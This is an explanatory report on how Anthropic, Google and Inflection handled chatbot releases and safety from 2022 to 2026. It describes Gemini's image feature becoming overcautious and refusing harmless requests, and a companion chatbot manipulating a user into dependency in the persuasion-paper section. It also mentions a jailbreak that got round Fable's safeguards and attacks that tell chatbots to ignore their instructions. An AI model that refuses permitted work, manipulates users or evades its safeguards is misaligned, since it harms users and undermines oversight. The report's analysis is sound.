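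Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, grades its own progress and can change the goals. Some are undemanding, such as one that the company met simply by launching ambitious research projects on security. Another was harder to meet. It required an internal method that was at least as good at finding ways around the biological and chemical safeguards as hundreds of outside participants in a reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

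### Crossing the threshold for automated research

Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at double the previous rate, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

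Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, so its effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so to double its rate the company would have to grow by a factor of about 81 in one year, rather than 18.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold, so that it is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Four months later the company decided that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November that bases this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on Anthropic's overall rate of progress. On 9 November Anthropic had said that its newest model did not meet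 the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just examined Anthropic with unusual access to private data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

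The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said this material could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who fears a race, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

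The policy was originally designed to require a pause if a model reached a new threshold without adequate protections. The 2026 version requires a delay at this threshold only if the evidence about competitors fits one of the first two rows of the table. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to determine whether it does.

### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

In 2026 Anthropic again limited access to a powerful model, this time because of what users might do with it. Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. From April, Anthropic gave it to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. They belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software.

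Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview has more in common with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 than with its own handling of Claude in 2022. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, whereas Anthropic kept Claude entirely private because it feared a race. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to give defenders some time with the model before attackers had anything comparable.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Both have the same weights, but in Fable, safeguards detect questions on risky subjects and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, to answer. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards sometimes catch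 harmless requests, but says they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Someone soon found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The figure covers only the known technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block others. The episode also shows that Anthropic had been less cautious than the government wanted, since it had considered the model safe to release three weeks before.

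Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions. On 9 November 2026 it released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for defensive or medical work must apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic can sell a dangerous model widely without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities only because it keeps the weights on servers it controls.

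### Whether the caution is branding

Some critics regard Anthropic's caution as marketing. Others accept that the company does useful safety research but say it makes competition more dangerous by building some of the most powerful models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2024 that voluntary rules "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". The 2026 rewrite partly supports his warning, though Anthropic justified it by citing competitors' behaviour, not profit.

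Anthropic does not deny that safety helps its business. Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Withholding its best model can also publicize the model's abilities better than most advertisements could. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes months of headlines about Mythos's extraordinary abilities before Anthropic launched a version for the public.

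Decisions that cost money are therefore better evidence than statements or reputation. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is the clearest example, because the company had no product, could expect one to bring in money and investors, and gave up a head start over its closest rival. It gained credibility among people worried about AI, but that was worth far less than the lead in consumer chatbots. Restricting Mythos Preview also meant turning away paying customers for about two months, although Anthropic was short of computing power and might not have been able to serve many more.

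Amodei also says that Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports made some of its suppliers "very angry". This support is a commercial risk but less clearly a sacrifice, because the same limits hinder Chinese competitors. In his November 2026 essay, he claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also admits there that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he calls for AI companies to slow down. METR had found that month that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

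Other critics doubt that Anthropic would keep its commitments under pressure. One has urged Anthropic's employees to ask whether their leaders would break a promise to avoid falling behind competitors. The same critic accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation.

Anthropic's 2022 decision to withhold Claude is hard to explain as branding, since the company did not advertise it at the time and lost far more than it gained. The criticism that its caution gives way to competition has much better support. Anthropic stopped waiting in 2022 when a competitor released a chatbot, and since February 2026 its written rules have allowed it to do the same with far more powerful models.

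## Google loosens its own rules after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic stopped holding Claude back after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google changed course for much the same reason. Until November 2022, the risk to a company's brand was a reason to keep a chatbot private. After ChatGPT's success, a company famous for its AI research could also hurt its reputation by not offering one. Google lowered some of its standards within weeks. Character.AI's launch in September 2022 therefore looks far more daring by Google's standards at the time than by its standards the following spring.

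Google's leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. The employees said the leaders decided the public might forgive a new product's faults as long as Google called it an "experiment".

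That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, met the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles. Google scored each product in several categories to decide whether it was ready for release. Gennai told the group that products still needed 100% on child safety, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Google's leaders had cited fairness as one of their reasons for refusing to release Meena.

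Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, gave the same message to a council of research and safety executives, telling them to fast-track AI projects. Some answered that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the newspaper's account, reports that she quoted Walker as saying "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". The recording is stronger evidence than most of what is known about Google's earlier refusals, because it preserves a named manager's words to her colleagues.

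### Bard's announcement and release

Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February 2023. Google first gave it to "trusted testers" and promised to open it more widely within weeks. Bard used a much smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Pichai gave no safety reason for using the smaller model, so the choice is not much evidence of caution.

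Microsoft presented its own chatbot, part of its search engine Bing, the next day. Google employees called the Bard announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley" in internal messages seen by CNBC, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Elizabeth Reid, by then head of search, denied at an antitrust trial that Google had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* openly disbelieves her. Her denial is more plausible for the release than for the announcement, because Google didn't open Bard to the public until 21 March, about six weeks after Microsoft's launch.

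Before opening Bard to the public, Google asked employees to test it and received several warnings. One employee called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. These examples do not show how often Bard gave dangerous advice, and some employees thought it was safer than competing chatbots.

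Gennai's team had also documented the dangers of chatbots in general, including false information, mass harassment, and harm to users who become emotionally attached. So the worry about users' dependency raised in the LaMDA paper had reached the people who reviewed Google's products.

In March two members of the team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputes this and told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should release Bard, because it was an experiment.

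Her explanation shows that the label, which Google's leaders had chosen partly to win the public's forgiveness, also took away the reviewers' chance to object. Whichever account of the edited document is right, two people whose job was to assess the risk thought Bard was not ready, and Google launched it despite their advice.

Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Gennai pointed to Bard's continued training, guardrails and disclaimers, and a spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority. The defence has some merit, because Google released Bard in stages, first to testers and then to some of the public, with more preparation than the word "rushed" suggests. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked for steps like these before they left. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager on Meena, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

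But Bard was a much bigger step than AI Test Kitchen, an app Google had opened seven months earlier with a conversation limited to dogs. People could ask Bard about almost anything, and the main protection against false answers was a disclaimer, as at Character.AI. By the time Inflection and Mistral released their first products later in 2023, Google was no longer withholding its chatbots.

### Images of people, February 2024

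About a year after announcing Bard, Google renamed it Gemini and added a feature that generated pictures, including pictures of people. Google's engineers had adjusted the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people, and to show people of varied ethnicity when a user asked for football players, for example.

Raghavan (2024) explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that both the variety and the filtering went wrong. The engineers had not allowed for requests for a specific kind of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting. Over time the model also became far more cautious than they intended and refused harmless requests. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

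Google turned off the generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature and promised to test it extensively before restoring it. The company was still willing to withdraw a product, at least when its faults were public and embarrassing. Before 2022, Google's managers had worried that a chatbot would repeat the prejudices in its training text, but this failure came from an attempt to correct such prejudices. More testing before release would probably have found the problem, since an ordinary request for a historical scene could trigger it.

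Raghavan promised that Google would act whenever it identified a problem with Gemini, but not that Gemini would stop giving offensive or inaccurate results. Before ChatGPT, such results were one reason Google kept LaMDA private. By 2024 Google accepted that a public product would sometimes produce them, and relied more on fixing problems as they appeared.

### The revised AI Principles, February 2025

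On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles it had used to justify its refusals. The principles had still listed four "Applications we will not pursue" on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). The new version dropped the list. Google's post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, reduces the principles to three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

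| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and surveillance | Excluded weapons, and surveillance that violates accepted norms | No exclusion |
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | On the list of applications Google would not pursue | No exclusion |
| Benefits and risks | Google would proceed where it believed that benefits substantially exceeded foreseeable risks | Google will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
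| International law and human rights | Excluded technology whose purpose contravenes them | Google will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles |

News coverage of the revision focused on weapons and surveillance, which have little to do with chatbots. Google also dropped its rule against technology likely to cause overall harm. That change matters more here, because the rule could in theory have covered a companion chatbot. Dropping it probably had little practical effect, since Google had always judged its own compliance and had already released Bard while the rule was in force. The revised rules still call for weighing benefits against risks. So the revision mostly brought the written rules closer to what the company had been doing for two years.

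Google gave two reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which the company thought democracies should lead. Anthropic gave a reason similar to the second a year later, when it no longer promised to stop by itself. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone does not establish a connection.

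In the same announcement, Google introduced a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, which sets out how the company tests its most powerful models for severe risks. The new version recommended stronger security against model theft, added a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous abilities, and addressed the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, these additions did not cover a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot.

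Google was also slow to publish some of its safety results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google may have finished the tests before the release, but for those weeks people could use the model while outside experts could not examine Google's case that it was safe.

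### Gemini for schoolchildren

Google kept its strictest rules for protecting children. In December 2022, Gennai left the 100% threshold for child safety in place, and her team still had to review features for children, though most other products did not need its review.

In 2025 Google opened the Gemini app to school accounts for students under 18, with stricter content policies than for adults, according to TechRadar's *Google rolls out Gemini for schools and students*. The main safeguard was that features like Gemini were "off by default for teen students" until a school's administrators turned them on, as Google promised in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age*.

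Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children, tested the school version and published its findings in January 2026. It was particularly concerned about answers unsuited to a child's age and limited support for mental health. It also noted that administrators could not turn off individual features that might be unsafe, such as mental health support. It recommended direct supervision for children aged 6 to 12.

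Seven months later, on 10 August 2026, Google instead began turning on Gemini by default for "students of all ages" in Classroom, its software for managing lessons, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). It had previously done so only for students aged 18 and over. The change affected schools that had allowed Gemini for students, including any that had assumed this meant only their 18-year-olds. Unless those schools changed their settings, the same permission now covered 11-year-olds too. Schools that had switched Gemini off for students were not affected.

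Google defended the change by saying that it had announced the plan in June, giving schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. It also argued that the Classroom version was grounded in course materials and effective teaching practices, according to Education Week (2026). These are reasonable points about a teaching tool, but schools now had to opt out of Gemini rather than opt in.

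A second dispute concerned Google's search engine, which now puts AI-written answers above or in place of the usual links. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes Common Sense Media's test of the search engine. Researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on, and analysed more than 2,100 AI answers. They found inaccurate information, instructions for making deepfakes, and poor handling of mental health crises. Common Sense Media reported that the AI features completed all 180 homework assignments in the test and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk.

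Google rejected the report, saying that it tested "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that parents could turn Search off (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe for kids*). Deliberately difficult questions do not show how often ordinary searches go wrong, and LaMDA's score on provocative questions had the same limitation. They are still a sensible way to look for rare but severe failures, and a suicidal child may well write something ambiguous. Letting parents turn off Search also does not answer the complaint that nobody could turn off only its AI.

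On 3 November Google reversed the August default, saying it would turn off its AI tools for school accounts unless administrators turned them on. McNeal (2026) explains in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that under the first version of the plan, schools that refused AI would also lose Google Search. Later that day Google clarified that schools could have Search without Gemini, though Search would still include AI answers. The company said this gave schools "more choice, not less". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools. His city had already paused generative AI for students up to eighth grade for a year and banned companion chatbots in every grade.

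When Google announced the change, it planned to start in the United States and continue worldwide but had not set a date, according to CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026). So its most cautious recent decision about children had not yet taken effect when the company was criticised for it.

At home, parents could only allow Gemini or block it completely. In November 2026 Google appeared to be working on daily time limits, according to *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026), and on alerts to parents when a child discusses self-harm. Gemini already filtered its answers to children but could not notify a parent, according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026). These tools would address dependency and crisis, the dangers that a filter on single answers handles worst, but Google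 was building them after it had given children the chatbot.

### The paper on persuasion

Google's researchers had described those dangers in detail two years earlier. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, April 2024) examined how chatbots change what people believe and do. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and the others at Google's research division, its Jigsaw unit and three universities.

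El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken their ability to decide for themselves. Either can lead to a bad result, which they call outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation also causes process harm, because it damages a person's autonomy even if nothing else goes wrong.

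They argued that AI companies mostly guard against bad outcomes, for instance by forbidding text that encourages self-harm. Such rules work in clear cases but can miss influence that builds up in small steps over a long conversation. The team therefore looked for the features that make a chatbot persuasive and sorted them into six groups:

- trust and rapport, such as flattery, agreement and simulated empathy
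- anthropomorphism, such as a human name or claims to have feelings
- personalisation, such as remembering what a user has revealed
- deception, such as false expertise
- manipulative strategies, such as threats or turning someone against others
- changes to how choices appear, such as preselected options

In one of their examples, a romantic AI companion tries to keep a user talking by convincing them that nobody else cares about them as much. The LaMDA team had conceded in 2022 that its method could not detect dependency, and El-Sayed and colleagues explained in far more detail how a chatbot might cause it. They suggested testing for manipulative features, training classifiers to detect them, and instructing models not to use them.

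The paper's appendices list the harms that persuasion might lead to and the people most at risk. One example of physical harm is "A user is persuaded to take their own life". A Belgian man had already died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. El-Sayed and colleagues also wrote that children are easier to manipulate than adults, adolescents are more impressionable, and people using chatbots as companions are more vulnerable.

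The researchers did not test any of this on children. They relied on earlier research, much of it about people persuading other people, and said they believed the findings would apply to chatbots. They listed the suicide example and the vulnerability of children in separate tables, so the paper does not quite predict that a companion chatbot would lead a child to suicide. A reader considering a deal with a companion chatbot company popular with teenagers could easily have connected the two.

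### The deal with Character.AI

In August 2024, Google paid Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of their staff. In *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, Dupré points to the persuasion paper and argues that researchers in Google's most prized laboratory knew of the risks before the company paid. Google had also named Character.AI the best app with AI in 2023.

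The executives who approved the deal may not have read the paper, since Google's researchers publish hundreds of papers a year. Dupré asked Google whether its leaders had known about the research and whether it had reviewed Character.AI's safety before investing, but a spokesperson declined to answer. Google instead gave a general statement that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies", that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models, and that it had not used them in its products. It added that it took "a cautious and responsible approach" to its own AI products and tested them rigorously.

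The statement may be accurate about the models and still be misleading about the relationship. Google could pay to license Character.AI's models without using them. But "unrelated" is a strange description of a company whose founders Google had just rehired in a deal worth billions. Families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children have also made claims against Google.

The deal is better evidence of what Google valued in 2024 than of its approach to releasing chatbots, since Character.AI's chatbots were already public and Google did not add them to its own products. Shazeer had left Google in 2021 because it would not release his chatbot, and he had then released one without solving the problems he knew about. Google paid a very large sum for the deal that brought him back, and made him a co-leader of Gemini, its most important AI project. His talent is enough to explain the appointment,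 as he had helped to invent the Transformer, but his record on caution did not prevent it.

Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, quotes him calling the move "a difficult decision" and praising his colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began. In their announcements, neither man complained about delayed products or suggested that Google had become too cautious again.

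### Caution in research and in products

Google kept studying the dangers of its technology after it began accepting more of those dangers in its products. In early 2025, Google said its teams had published more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, and DeepMind researchers worked on later studies of human-like chatbots. This suggests that Google's researchers were still concerned about harm to users, including harms that Character.AI had largely ignored.

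Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that the company had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI tools or try to stop them. The responsible AI team lost at least three members in that January's layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for sensitive areas such as biometrics and children and for some work for Google's cloud customers. Research papers required a review. If these employees are right, Google was then more careful about the research it published than about many of the products it released.

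In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper on the privacy and security risks of the largest models. He published it through his university and resigned in 2023, complaining of "research censorship" and "premature deployment". The persuasion paper, however, suggests that by 2024 Google was willing to publish some frank warnings, which makes it harder to argue that the company suppressed criticism of chatbots in general.

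Google maintains that its research and its products have not drifted apart. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) say the company's latest report describes how it applies its AI Principles to both. The report (Google, 2026) calls the company's responsible approach "fully embedded" in product development and research. It says Google tests its models with automated attacks and has human experts oversee the most advanced systems. This testing is more extensive than anything Google described for Meena in 2020. Google published the report in February 2026, a month after Common Sense Media criticised Gemini's support for children's mental health. That August, Google extended Gemini in Classroom to younger students.

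## Inflection releases Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind, 2022 to 2025

Like Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Mustafa Suleyman worked on LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it. Suleyman, a vice-president for AI products, left in January 2022, shortly after they did. His next chatbot, Pi, had several of the limits that Character.AI's chatbots lacked.

### What Suleyman says about LaMDA

In Masters of Scale's *Empathy in AI*, in summer 2023, Suleyman told Reid Hoffman, his co-founder at Inflection, that in 2020 he had joined a team of five or six people working on Meena, the chatbot that became LaMDA. He remembered the model as much smaller than GPT-2, but the version Google described in January 2020 was larger, so his memory of the details may be unreliable.

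Suleyman said his team tried "really hard" to launch LaMDA, but Google was unwilling to take the risk. He added that many people there could see that it might unseat the company's search business, and that a company finds it very hard to compete with itself. According to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he said on a podcast in 2025 that probably half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search, while the other half thought it was the future of search.

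Suleyman comes closer than any other named former executive to saying that Google was protecting its search business. He was well placed to hear concerns about search, since he had led the team connecting LaMDA to Google's search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of LinkedIn and Google DeepMind release a chatbot* (2023). But he was running a competitor when he gave the first interview and working for another when he gave the second. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, mainly blames public relations worries and the memory of Tay. The sceptics Suleyman describes also raised both safety and search, so his account makes the commercial motive more credible but doesn't show that it was the deciding one.

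Suleyman's reason for leaving is less clear than he made it sound in 2025, when he said "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA". He did not mention LaMDA or any frustration over launches in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a long interview about his move to the venture capital firm in January 2022. He talked about wanting to work with bold founders, and apologised for the harsh management style that had led DeepMind colleagues to complain. People rarely criticise an employer as they leave, so this omission does not disprove his later account, but frustration may have been only one of his reasons.

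### From founding to release

Suleyman, Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection within a few months of that interview and had raised $225 million by May 2022. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gave that purpose as improving "human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and working for the common good. Suleyman had tried something similar when Google bought DeepMind, where he and his co-founders asked for an ethics and safety board. He later said he was not sure it had succeeded.

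Inflection announced a first version of Pi, short for "personal intelligence", on 8 March 2023, and opened it to the public on 2 May, free and at first only in English. Konrad reports in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi* that users had tested it for several months and that Inflection did not release its most advanced models. The trial period was a modest form of staged release. Inflection may also have held back the better models out of caution, but smaller models are also cheaper to run.

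Pi came out five months after ChatGPT, and the later release had a safety advantage. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Inflection had studied how people got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, for instance by telling a chatbot to ignore its instructions or play a role, and had built defences against these methods. Inflection was founded in early 2022 and needed most of the time before Pi's release to train a model, so the late date is not itself evidence of caution.

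### One personality with fixed limits

Inflection wrote a single personality for Pi, whereas Character.AI let its users write the personalities. Suleyman said on Greylock's podcast that Pi would pick up some of a user's favourite expressions but keep a fairly consistent style, so that people could see it was separate from them.

Pi usually offered a few supportive words, restated what it had understood, and asked a question. When Konrad asked how to tell a boss about quitting, Pi expressed support, then asked why the person wanted to leave and whether they were sure. Inflection trained it to keep replies short, partly because a chatbot is more likely to say something inappropriate in a long reply. By contrast, a Character.AI character could answer in any manner its description suggested, including as a villain or a lover.

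Inflection also wanted Pi to be open about being software. Suleyman said it "shouldn't try to pretend that it's human", according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. In a demonstration for Konrad, Pi asked whether Suleyman was pulling its "non-existent leg". Common Sense Media's risk assessment found that Character.AI's characters might claim to be real despite the company's disclaimer.

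Romance was "off limits" for Pi. Suleyman said that if a conversation turned romantic, Pi would politely but firmly "friend zone" the user. Character.AI allowed romantic characters, and some people had already shown they would pay for them on Replika, an older companion service. Inflection gave up potential customers by refusing romance, so this limit is better evidence of caution than the company's legal structure or its promises.

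Inflection designed Pi to recommend professional help to anyone who wanted to harm themselves or others. The company would not tell Konrad how it detected distress. At the time, Character.AI hosted a character that introduced itself as a psychologist.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) gives a fuller account of how Pi handles crises. It states that Pi acknowledges the user's distress, directs them to local crisis services, and may interrupt or pause the conversation. It also restricts Pi to adults and has Pi disclose that it is an AI in the first chat and whenever a user asks. Inflection wrote the protocol to comply with a California law on companion chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done voluntarily or what it did in 2023.

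There is some outside evidence that the approach works. Researchers at Northeastern University tested leading AI systems with questions about self-harm and suicide. Sean White, who succeeded Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive, quotes their finding that only Pi responded to both test cases with nothing except contacts and resources for getting help. In *AI Safety*, White attributes this partly to treating each message as part of a longer conversation. If a user mentions feeling suicidal and later asks about the height of nearby bridges, Pi should connect the two. Two test cases are few, and White had an obvious interest in publicising the result, but the researchers did not work for him.

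### How raters shaped Pi's tone

In the year before launch, Inflection hired about 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, to make Pi more sensitive, more accurate and more light-hearted where appropriate. Suleyman said on Greylock's podcast that Inflection trained Pi by showing it two to four answers to the same question, with the good ones marked. People wrote some of the answers and other versions of the AI wrote the rest. Pi learned which behaviour Inflection wanted after many thousands of comparisons, sometimes millions.

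In the usual form of this method, a program learns to give every answer a score, s, that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose a user writes that a friend has stopped calling. Answer A is "That sounds painful. Have you been able to ask her why?" and answer B is "Friendships often fade. Try joining a club." If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

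Inflection has not confirmed that it used this formula. In its 2023 technical memo, *Inflection-1*, the company referred only to a "proprietary adaptation process" and promised details later. Google had published far more about how it made LaMDA safe.

LaMDA's raters mostly decided whether an answer broke a rule. Comparing two answers can also teach a model tone, because one of two harmless answers may be kinder or less preachy. But the comparisons Suleyman described were still between individual answers, so they had the same limitation the LaMDA paper had acknowledged and could not show whether a user was becoming dependent. They might have made dependency more likely if raters consistently preferred the warmer answer.

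Some early users found Pi too careful. Konrad called it "relentlessly bland", and the New York Times reporter compared it to a character in the television comedy *Veep* who talks at length without committing to anything. Pi still made factual mistakes. When two Forbes reporters asked it who Konrad was, it confused him with the journalist who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos.

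### An invitation to confide

Pi limited romance but allowed emotional closeness, its main attraction. In its launch announcement, Inflection AI called Pi a "confidante" that was "on your team, in your corner". Suleyman spoke of a lasting and eventually "ever-present relationship" with an AI, and wanted people to take out their frustrations on Pi instead of on the people around them.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, objected that "the performance of empathy is not empathy". She thought companion, therapist and best friend were among the few roles in which people need other people. In her view, having a chatbot refuse romance solves only a small part of the problem, because a user can come to rely on a friend as much as on a lover.

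Hoffman answered that Pi should send people back to their friends, for example by helping someone who had quarrelled with a friend prepare for their next conversation. He also said that if a person used Pi for only five minutes, "that's great", and Suleyman wanted a business model that did not reward keeping people on the service. These aims were sensible, but Inflection had not yet decided how to charge for Pi, so nobody could tell whether the need for revenue would lead the company to abandon them.

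Inflection later began to advertise heavy use of Pi. It published its first user figures in March 2024, when it announced a new model, Inflection-2.5. Pi had 1 million daily and 6 million monthly users, who had exchanged more than 4 billion messages with it, according to Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024). OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT the previous November. Inflection also said the average conversation lasted 33 minutes and one in ten lasted more than an hour.

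Conversation length is a poor measure of benefit or harm. Suleyman once spent 30 minutes, close to the average, working out with Pi why the repair to his espresso machine had failed, which suggests neither loneliness nor dependency. Another user might spend the same half hour every night on a problem that a friend or a doctor could help with. Inflection's figures do not distinguish between the two or measure how either user was doing a month later.

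### The trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers

The best experiment on the question tested ChatGPT rather than Pi. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They registered their main questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

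The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They discussed anything they liked, a set personal subject such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal subject such as how historical events shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

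On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. Random assignment supports conclusions about topics and voices, but participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about time is only a correlation. A failing marriage, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

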